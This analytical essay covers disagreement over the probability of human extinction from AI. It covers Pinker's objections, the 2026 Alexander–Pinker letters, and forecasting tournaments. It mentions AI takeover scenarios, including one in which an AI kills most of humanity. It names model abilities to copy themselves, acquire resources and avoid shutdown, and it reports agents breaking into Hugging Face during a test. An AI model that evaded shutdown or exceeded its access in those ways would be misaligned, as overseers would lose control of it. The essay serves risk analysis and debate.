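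The weakest part of this answer is the timing. Marcus wrote it when he thought superintelligence was far away, but if AI is already speeding up AI research as much as some proponents think, regulators can't safely leave loss of control for later. His list from July 2025 suggests he shouldn't want them to. It includes "incomplete or poor control over that AI" among the ingredients of disaster, so the one route to doom he has put a number on, which starts with a reckless billionaire, already involves a loss of control.

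## Steven Pinker: declining to give a number

Marcus thought a rough probability of extinction was worth having. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks such numbers mostly reflect the people who give them. He argued this in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book on how reason and science have improved human life, and in a newspaper essay adapted from it. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often it ends badly. So when someone gives an event a probability of .01 or .0001, Pinker wrote, the figure "is essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence".

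Pinker's argument applies to low estimates as well as high ones. A proponent's 10% expresses a degree of confidence, and so do Ng's one in ten million and the 0.01% that the lists credit to LeCun. A skeptic who agrees with Pinker can't quote a tiny figure as if someone had measured it.

Pinker knew that researchers sometimes try to do better than guess. They plot past wars or cyberattacks by size and often find a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than *x* is

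P(size > x) = C / x^α

where *C* and *α* are constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, enormous events are rare but not astronomically rare. To get from the events on record to one a thousand times larger, you divide the chance by 1000^α. That means dividing by about 32 if *α* is 0.5, and by 1,000 if *α* is 1. Pinker objected that the few scattered data points at the extreme end don't follow a smooth curve, so nobody can extend the curve reliably. "All we know is that very bad things can happen," he concluded.

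Pinker also thinks estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe tend to be too high. Like Ng, he believes people overrate disasters they can picture easily. He adds that people pay more attention to bad news, and that commentators who predict disaster look more responsible than those who don't. These are decent reasons to lower a frightening estimate, but they aren't enough to work out by how much.

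Pinker wrote that risk assessment falls apart for "highly improbable events in complex systems", but this applies to AI extinction only if it is highly improbable, and people disagree about whether it is. Alexander puts the chance somewhere above one in five.

### Has he granted any chance at all?

Pinker came closest to a concession in the essay when he wrote, "No one can prophesy that a cataclysm will never happen." This covers every kind of cataclysm, including asteroids and wandering black holes, and it only follows Cromwell's rule. He counted annihilation by AI among the threats that struck him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug".

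The Y2K bug came from old programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. Experts warned that on January 1, 2000, computers would read the year as 1900 and crash, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand, one of the first countries to reach the new year, and nothing happened. The programmers took the credit, but Pinker pointed out that many countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared had no problems either.

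Y2K provides unusually good evidence that an alarm was false, because the countries that didn't prepare served as a comparison group. Superhuman AI might not allow such a comparison, because if the people who warn of catastrophe are right, one badly built system could kill people in careful countries too. Pinker himself wrote that Y2K doesn't mean every warning is a false alarm.

His later remarks don't go much further. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog co-written by the economist Tyler Cowen, Pinker called discussions of the threat "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and other sources of knowledge, and described them as chains of dubious assumptions. In a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that a runaway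 AI able to do and know anything "seems rather remote". That allows some chance of such an AI, but he was not describing the chance that everyone dies.

Pinker isn't known to have said that extinction from AI has a small but nonzero probability. He explained Bayes' theorem at length in his 2021 book *Rationality*, so he would hardly insist on zero if asked. But anyone who lists him among the skeptics who "admit" the risk is inferring that admission.

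He has said much more about his reasons. Like LeCun, he thinks people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also finds it absurd that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, or that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would misunderstand a simple request. His point about misunderstood requests resembles Mitchell's about common sense, and Byrnes's answer to her applies to Pinker as well. Testing can itself be risky, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

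Pinker's conversation with Deutsch shows that he shares a premise with his opponents. Deutsch thought the most plausible route to doom was a slave revolt by machines that are really people and want their freedom. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Following the philosopher David Hume, he said that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. His opponents agree, and this is one of their main reasons for worrying. An intelligent system won't necessarily want to rule or to be kind, so the outcome depends on which goals its builders manage to give it.

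Pinker expected knowledge to be the bottleneck. A machine can't develop a new drug by reasoning alone, because somebody has to run the clinical trial, and trials take time. That's a good argument against a machine quickly coming to know everything. It's weaker in mathematics and software, where a machine can check much of its work without waiting for results from the outside world. A machine could also be dangerous long before it knew everything.

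### The alarm of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a thread on X accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days the thread had more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Coxon had spent about three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who still led Anthropic's alignment science team, backed the thread, which might otherwise have passed as one disgruntled person's opinion. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

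People who had never heard of p(doom) were appalled. Axios explained that people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while everyone else hears a safety warning. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called his colleagues to a briefing. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die.

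Hubinger's number changed as it spread. In a newsletter that otherwise made a sensible complaint about how scientific the 10% sounded, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, described it as a chance of destruction by 2030. Hubinger had said a decade. If you spread a 10% risk evenly over ten years, only about 4% of it falls before the end of 2030, so the mistake more than doubles the yearly danger. (He may not spread it evenly, but he didn't say.)

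### Challenge and reply

On September 20, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous," he wrote. He also accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI only because they are male, or can't be trusted because they live unconventionally.

Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), choosing to "delope", a dueling term for firing into the ground. He denied insulting Alexander, apologized for any accidental offense, and called public debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers and depends on who turns up to watch. He agreed with Alexander that bets help people think clearly, but said they should be about predictions that someone can check.

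Pinker stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the one in which a machine turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips. He then listed four arguments and invited Alexander to answer them.

Alexander (2026) accepted on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because California law forbids duels and he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been "dishonorable".

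Pinker first argued that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. He expected progress to level off eventually, but said nobody has a good argument that it will do so just short of human ability.

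Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Alexander, Pinker, Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued over language models that couldn't add one trophy to two trophies on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." By October 2026, Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

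Alexander also defended the idea of intelligence as a single quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of a general factor of intelligence, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The pattern seems to hold for AI too, since the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

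Alexander is clearly right about the direction of progress, and Pinker was wrong about it several times. But this supports only the first step in the argument that AI could cause extinction, which is that machines will become far more capable than people. Such machines can exist without killing us, and Pinker's other reasons for calm don't depend on machines remaining limited.

Pinker answered at much greater length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI fills the prairies with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it finds people an obstacle, infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, and sends drones after the survivors.

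Pinker reported, without giving dates, that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. He did mention that the forecasters considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year. But in the scenario, 2027 is when AI overtakes its human makers, and the killing comes three years later.

Pinker added that Alexander's odds made extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and linked to a prediction market. The joke is awkward for someone who distrusts probabilities of events that nobody can replay, since the 2028 nomination will happen only once. Pinker could answer that elections come round regularly and that traders lose money when they get them wrong. If so, he objects to numbers that nobody can check, not to putting numbers on single events.

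Alexander's figures are open to that objection. They come from different posts, and Pinker's range is wide enough to suggest that the answer depends partly on when Alexander gives it. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Alexander's odds as 25% to 30% and quotes Pinker calling them "moods with decimal points". Still, moods that stay between 20% and 33% are far from "preposterous", which looks like a mood too.

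### The case against using the numbers in policy

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of doubt into a recommendation for governments. They examined the ways someone might justify such a probability and argued that none works for extinction from AI.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can price a driver's policy because millions of similar drivers have had accidents or avoided them. With no AI extinctions to count, people have to choose some other group of events, and the answer depends on the choice. No new technology has wiped us out, but many species that met a cleverer one did badly. Pinker's own essay includes a base rate, since he mentions that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which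 works out to roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any given century. But that rate comes from mammals that weren't building AI, so we can infer little from it about a species that is.

Without past cases, a tested model can sometimes support a probability estimate, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a post on the September alarm, the software engineer Gold (2026) contrasted people who predict extinction with epidemiologists, who had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from during Covid. Nobody has a theory that good of what a superintelligence would do. Ng's three multiplied steps are a model of a sort, but nobody has tested it.

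The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that some people forecast world events much better than others, and you might trust their judgement even if they can't explain it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) described Tetlock's method as pinning the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. He noted that waiting "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the forecast is the death of all humans.

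Even for disasters that leave somebody to keep score, small probabilities are very hard to grade. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%, and none of them happens. After *n* questions, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a factor of

(0.9999 / 0.99)ⁿ

If none of the events happen, ten questions favor a forecast of one in ten thousand over one in a hundred by a factor of only 1.1. It takes about 300 questions to reach 20 to 1. An excellent record on elections and wars, where most of the probabilities are far from 0 or 1, therefore doesn't show that someone can tell these two probabilities apart. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection to forecasting tournaments, which have produced estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

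Tetlock is now trying to get around the problem. Harford describes a project called AIRO, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at less than 5% by 2050. Small disasters happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored, and a forecaster who gets those right may deserve some trust about bigger ones. The idea is sensible, but Pinker's objection to power laws applies here too, because someone still has to extrapolate from disasters that happen to one a million times larger. Extinction might also happen in a way that doesn't resemble small accidents at all.

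Gold is happy for people to put numbers on their beliefs to compare and revise them, but objects to publicizing those numbers, because most people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team assume it is based on data. Gold also argues that Hubinger, who left college in 2019, isn't an expert in the sense people imagine. That's a fair warning to reporters, but experience doesn't settle the question, since Hinton and LeCun each have about forty years of it and disagree completely.

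Harford's own doubt is about whether forecasts are useful. He writes that people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. An astrologer at the court of Louis XI, suspecting that the king meant to kill him, predicted that his own death would come three days before the king's. Even a sincere and accurate forecast may not be useful. Harford describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but forgot to ask what kind of machine it would come in, so they didn't consider laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew p(doom) was exactly 3% would have a better idea of how much to spend, but it still wouldn't know whether to guard virus laboratories or data centers.

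Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments adopt policies that are worth having across a wide range of estimates of the risk, including very low ones. They opposed restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the danger is serious. They also argued on democratic grounds that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

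### Uncertain, therefore fine?

Even if all of this is right and every published p(doom) is worthless, it doesn't follow that the risk is low. Before he challenged Pinker, Alexander had named this mistake the safe uncertainty fallacy, which he described as saying that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore everything will be fine. He was answering Cowen in a March 2023 post, *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as large as AI will lead, and that we should go ahead with it.

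Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. If you know nothing and split the probability evenly between the possible outcomes, the result depends on how you list them. With "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If you divide the second into "AI does some harm", "AI does good" and "AI fizzles out", it falls to 25%. Proponents need evidence to get to 10%, just as skeptics need it to get to one in ten million.

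Pinker doesn't commit the fallacy in its pure form, because he has separate reasons for thinking that machines won't turn on us. But if those reasons make extinction unlikely, he does have an estimate, and it reflects his own confidence as much as anyone else's estimate reflects theirs. If they don't, he isn't justified in comparing the danger to Y2K. In the 2018 essay he wrote of exotic scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities", as if the two were much the same. You can usually ignore a minuscule risk, but an unknown one might be large.

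He also wanted people to "prioritize the threats", and he ranked climate change and nuclear war above AI. That ranking may be right, but making it requires some view of how likely each threat is.

Governments are in the same position, because they have to act one way or another. Say your house is worth $400,000 and full fire insurance costs $400 a year. If you turn it down because it isn't worth the money, you are acting as if the chance of losing the house this year is below one in a thousand, even if you never thought of a number. A government that leaves AI companies alone because safety rules would cost too much is likewise acting as if the chance of catastrophe is below some number. Saying that the probability is unknowable doesn't change this, though it does make it harder for voters to see what the government is assuming.

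Unlike an insurer, which pays out if the house burns, a given AI rule may not help at all. Nobody knows whether it would prevent anything, so a government can reject it without thinking the danger is small. A government can also look for measures that do well across the whole range of estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, without settling on one number. This approach works well for measures that impose little burden, but less well for their opposition to restricting development. That opposition would be reasonable if the risk were one in a million but very hard to defend if it were one in five, so to rule restrictions out, they need to believe that the risk probably isn't one in five.

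Pinker's best reply is that acting on a mere possibility can itself be disastrous. He cited the Iraq War, which George W. Bush defended by saying that America couldn't wait for a smoking gun that might be a mushroom cloud. Pinker also blamed the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. These examples are powerful, but they don't count against estimating probabilities. Bush's argument was persuasive because it skipped the question of how likely a nuclear attack was, and a public debate about that probability might have helped.

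He also worried that people who think humanity is finished will stop trying to save it. In a 2013 survey in four countries, most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey can't show which belief came first, but the effect is plausible, and it's a reason for proponents to talk about what can be done as well as the odds.

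Gowers reacted to the same uncertainty in the opposite way. Because the stakes are so high, he wants as many people as possible to think about the risk. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average (0.001 multiplied by eight billion people). The calculation works without knowing the total risk, provided it is at least 0.1%. But it assumes that mathematicians can achieve the 0.1% reduction, and that figure is supported by no more data than anyone's p(doom).

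### What the two men would have governments do

After two months of open letters, Pinker and Alexander agree on a fair amount. Robbins has Ayn Rand scold them for both thinking that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for the harm they cause. The summary under the headline of his September letter includes the concession that "the dangers of AI are real".

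But the satire makes Alexander and Pinker sound closer than they are. Robbins also reports that Alexander wants limits on computing power, and that he thinks things can go well, or at least safely, only if alignment research succeeds or humanity permanently bans minds smarter than its own. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who wants AI development to stop, says that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause but opposes a strategy of getting people to stop on their own and raise the alarm without waiting for an agreement. Alexander therefore agrees with Pinker about bans only for now, and would accept a permanent ban if alignment failed.

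Pinker told Deutsch that it would be wisest to build AIs "as tools rather than as agents or rivals". He meant this as engineering advice, and thought specialized machines would be more efficient anyway. But by 2026 the leading companies were rapidly building and selling general-purpose agents, so a government that followed his advice would have to interfere with their business much more than liability rules do.

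Their disagreement over a pause does depend on the odds. A treaty that delays new medicines by several years is a small loss compared with a one in four chance of extinction, but if the scenarios are preposterous, people die waiting for those medicines and the treaty prevents nothing. Pinker can support liability without giving a number, because liability is useful against ordinary harms too. But he can't explain why a pause would do more harm than good without saying roughly how unlikely he thinks the catastrophe is.

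## Forecasters who put numbers on the disagreement

Pinker and Alexander argued by open letter for two months, and neither conceded much. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Philip Tetlock, has twice brought together people who disagree about as much, paid them to argue, and recorded their probabilities before and after. Pinker's complaint that such numbers mostly measure confidence applies here too. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, also argues that ordinary probability isn't always the best tool when uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. But confidence is worth measuring, because someone who is confident for bad reasons ought to waver after weeks of good counterarguments.

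### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The other 89 were experts, including AI researchers, specialists in other dangers, and people at think tanks who study existential risk in general. Participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions.

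Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage they read another team's reasoning. The institute could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting human extinction, so it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts, both of which it could measure sooner.

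The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe, which the institute defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Superforecasters' estimates are the best evidence the skeptics have, but superforecasters are much less skeptical than the famous skeptics. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which is 38 times the figure that the lists attribute to LeCun and 38,000 times Ng's upper limit for the one route to extinction he considered. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. LeCun, by contrast, is quoted as ranking AI doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, though he may have meant a war with survivors.

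According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they wouldn't be around to be embarrassed if their forecasts for 2100 proved wrong. Karger and colleagues also point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

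The expert figure has other problems. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction by nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' median, and for AI the ratio was about eight. So part of the gap over AI may exist because some people find it easier to believe in the end of the world, whatever the cause.

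### Eight weeks of argument

In July 2023 Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before it began. In April and May of that year, the institute had run a smaller project that bears on his suggestion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

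The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organizers expected the eleven people in the "concerned" group to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, or other effective altruists had recommended most of the concerned group.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They debated on a private forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each participant had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

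The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual. That meant either human extinction or a collapse of civilization that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of prosperous people wouldn't count.

At the start the median skeptic said 0.10% and the median concerned participant said 25%. Eight weeks later they said 0.12% and 20%.

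The gap is still a factor of about 170, and arguments did little to narrow it. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. One had moved some probability to an AI takeover, which the definition excluded. Only one mentioned learning something relevant to the debate, about how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived.

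Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. At the end, each side summarized the other's best arguments, mostly as the other side would have put them. The skeptics knew that nobody had solved alignment and that companies had reasons to be reckless. The concerned group knew that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that most of the arguments were theoretical. Each group still found its own arguments more convincing.

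Much of the disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would be extinct by 2100, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than they are.

It would be unreasonable to expect more from the Munk Debate, which lasted an evening, or from an exchange of open letters. Failing to convert an informed opponent on stage doesn't necessarily mean that the speaker argued badly or that the opponent is stubborn. The comparison is limited because the institute deliberately chose people who already held strong, opposing views. Someone who has never thought about the subject may be easier to move, in either direction.

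### What would have changed their minds

Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers might shift people's estimates. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider an existential catastrophe. The best crux is one where a "yes" is reasonably likely and would change people's estimates a lot.

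For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. Each side mostly wanted to know whether the people it already trusted had changed their minds. Those people would presumably have had a reason, so this is less tribal than it sounds.

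The question that did most to bring the two sides together was about dangerous abilities. Would METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild? The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%. A "yes" would raise the skeptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. A "no" would lower the concerned participant's to just under 23%. For a typical pair, learning the answer should remove only about 5% of their disagreement. (OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which is uncomfortably close for something the median skeptic considered a one-in-a-hundred event, but hacking a company doesn't meet all three conditions.)

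Five percent sounds feeble, but it partly follows from arithmetic. If your beliefs are consistent, your estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold them:

p = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here *p* is today's estimate, *q* is the chance of a "yes", *a* is your estimate after a "yes", and *b* is your estimate after a "no". If *p* is 0.1% and *a* is 1%, then *q* can't be more than 10%, even if a "no" would lower your estimate to zero. Anyone at 0.1% must therefore think it unlikely that they will ever reach 1%. Skeptics who say they don't expect to change their minds much are being consistent, but they could be consistent and still be badly wrong.

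### Closer over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end of the project | 0.12% | 20% | about 170 |
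| More than 60% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | about 5 |
| Any of the bad outcomes, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The second row tests Marcus's argument that people are too spread out for anything to kill them all. The argument clearly matters to the skeptics, who thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill most of humanity as to cause an existential catastrophe. But the groups' estimates still differed by a factor of 32 for a disaster that would leave up to three billion survivors, so they disagree about far more than whether a few people would survive.

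Most of the agreement in the later rows comes from counting a wider range of outcomes rather than from lengthening the period. The wider range alone brings the ratio between the two groups' estimates down to about five by 2100, but it increases the gap from about 20 to 27 percentage points. Only the longer period brings the gap down to ten points. The skeptics' additional worries also differed from the concerned group's. They gave a 4% chance to a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, twice the concerned group's estimate.

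Still, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do something terrible within a thousand years. They differed from the concerned participants mainly in expecting it to happen later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three skeptics said never. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The skeptics thought that the remaining tasks would keep people in charge for a long time, that robots would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy such AI widely.

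Several skeptics considered even their own figures alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote.

### What AI researchers answer

Twenty-two people is a small sample, even if some of them worked 80 hours. The largest survey of AI researchers covered far more people in less depth. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the mean was about 16%.

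The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried researchers are. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so neither number is a probability of extinction alone, and neither is directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The wording mattered a good deal. Another random group of respondents got a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice as high, even though a narrower event can't be likelier than the broader one that contains it. Mentioning loss of control probably just made people think of that possibility.

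Researchers' forecasts of dates were even less consistent. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automating every *occupation* only by 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks.

The survey is also open to response bias, since only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted took part. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If none of the nonrespondents would have done so, the true share could be as low as about 6%. That assumption is extreme, since busy people who are worried also ignore surveys. Still, the figure "half of AI researchers" describes only the people who answered.

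The institute found a larger wording effect when it surveyed the public for the tournament. People who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave chances of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The examples may have been partly responsible, because odds are usually used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for elections. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. That's likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

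### How good have the forecasts been?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of three tests of language models.

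| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the three ratios gives odds of about 17 to 1 in the experts' favor. This calculation treats the three results as independent, but the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so the real evidence is weaker. Superforecasters had also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

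Both superforecasters and experts have since raised their expectations of AI, on average. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a survey from summer 2025 with one from April and May 2026. In the earlier survey, the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade" by 2040, on a par with credit cards. In the later one, the largest group (43%) chose "technology of the century", on a par with electricity. The share of experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

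Low estimates have some support from the tournament, where the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower chances of extinction from every source. That skill may go with good judgement, but it may also go with conventional opinions, and nobody knows whether it helps with forecasts about 2100. But a commenter on the announcement noticed that some of the top performers in Alexander's forecasting contests, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Another commenter, under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, guessed that Samotsvety had thought about the subject for longer and knew more about the technology.

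### From capability to extinction

It doesn't follow that the superforecasters were just as wrong about extinction, any more than it did for Pinker. For example, one question in the 2023 project was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The skeptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, giving it a 20% chance rather than 10%. Both groups also estimated in advance how likely a catastrophe would be if the answer turned out to be "yes". The median skeptic said 0.12%, and the median concerned participant said 20%, a little lower than if the answer was "no". AI has since solved far harder problems than most people had in mind in 2023, but by their own estimates, that shouldn't have made either group much more worried.

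Write the risk as

risk = *d* × *e*

where *d* is the chance that AI gains the upper hand over people before 2100 and *e* is the chance that it then kills everyone in time to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic puts *d* at 10% and *e* at 1.2%, which gives 0.12%. Now imagine that this skeptic has been hopelessly wrong about the pace of AI, and that *d* should be 100%. The risk rises tenfold to 1.2%. That's a big correction, but it's still far below the concerned group's 20%. Getting there would require a much higher *e*, which depends on what goals AI systems develop and how people respond, and a score on a mathematics test reveals little about either.

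Proponents can reply that the two factors aren't separate. If AI arrives sooner than expected, people have less time to learn how to control it, so *e* should rise as well. The skeptics were also calm partly because they believed the world generally changes slowly. That belief has failed repeatedly in AI, so they should trust it less when they apply it to extinction. These points are a decent reason to think the skeptics' estimates were too low, but they don't show by how much, and they don't support 20% in particular.

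In the institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had. Assuming AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job at some point this century, the superforecasters' median year for this was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Even these forecasts may be too slow. Superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with an 80% success rate. One model had already passed three hours in May.

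But expecting more powerful AI hasn't made them expect disaster. About 70% of the superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. The update has no new figure for extinction, so it's unclear whether the 0.38% from 2022 has changed. It would be worth finding out, because the skeptics of 2023 said a rise to 5% would do the most to change their minds.

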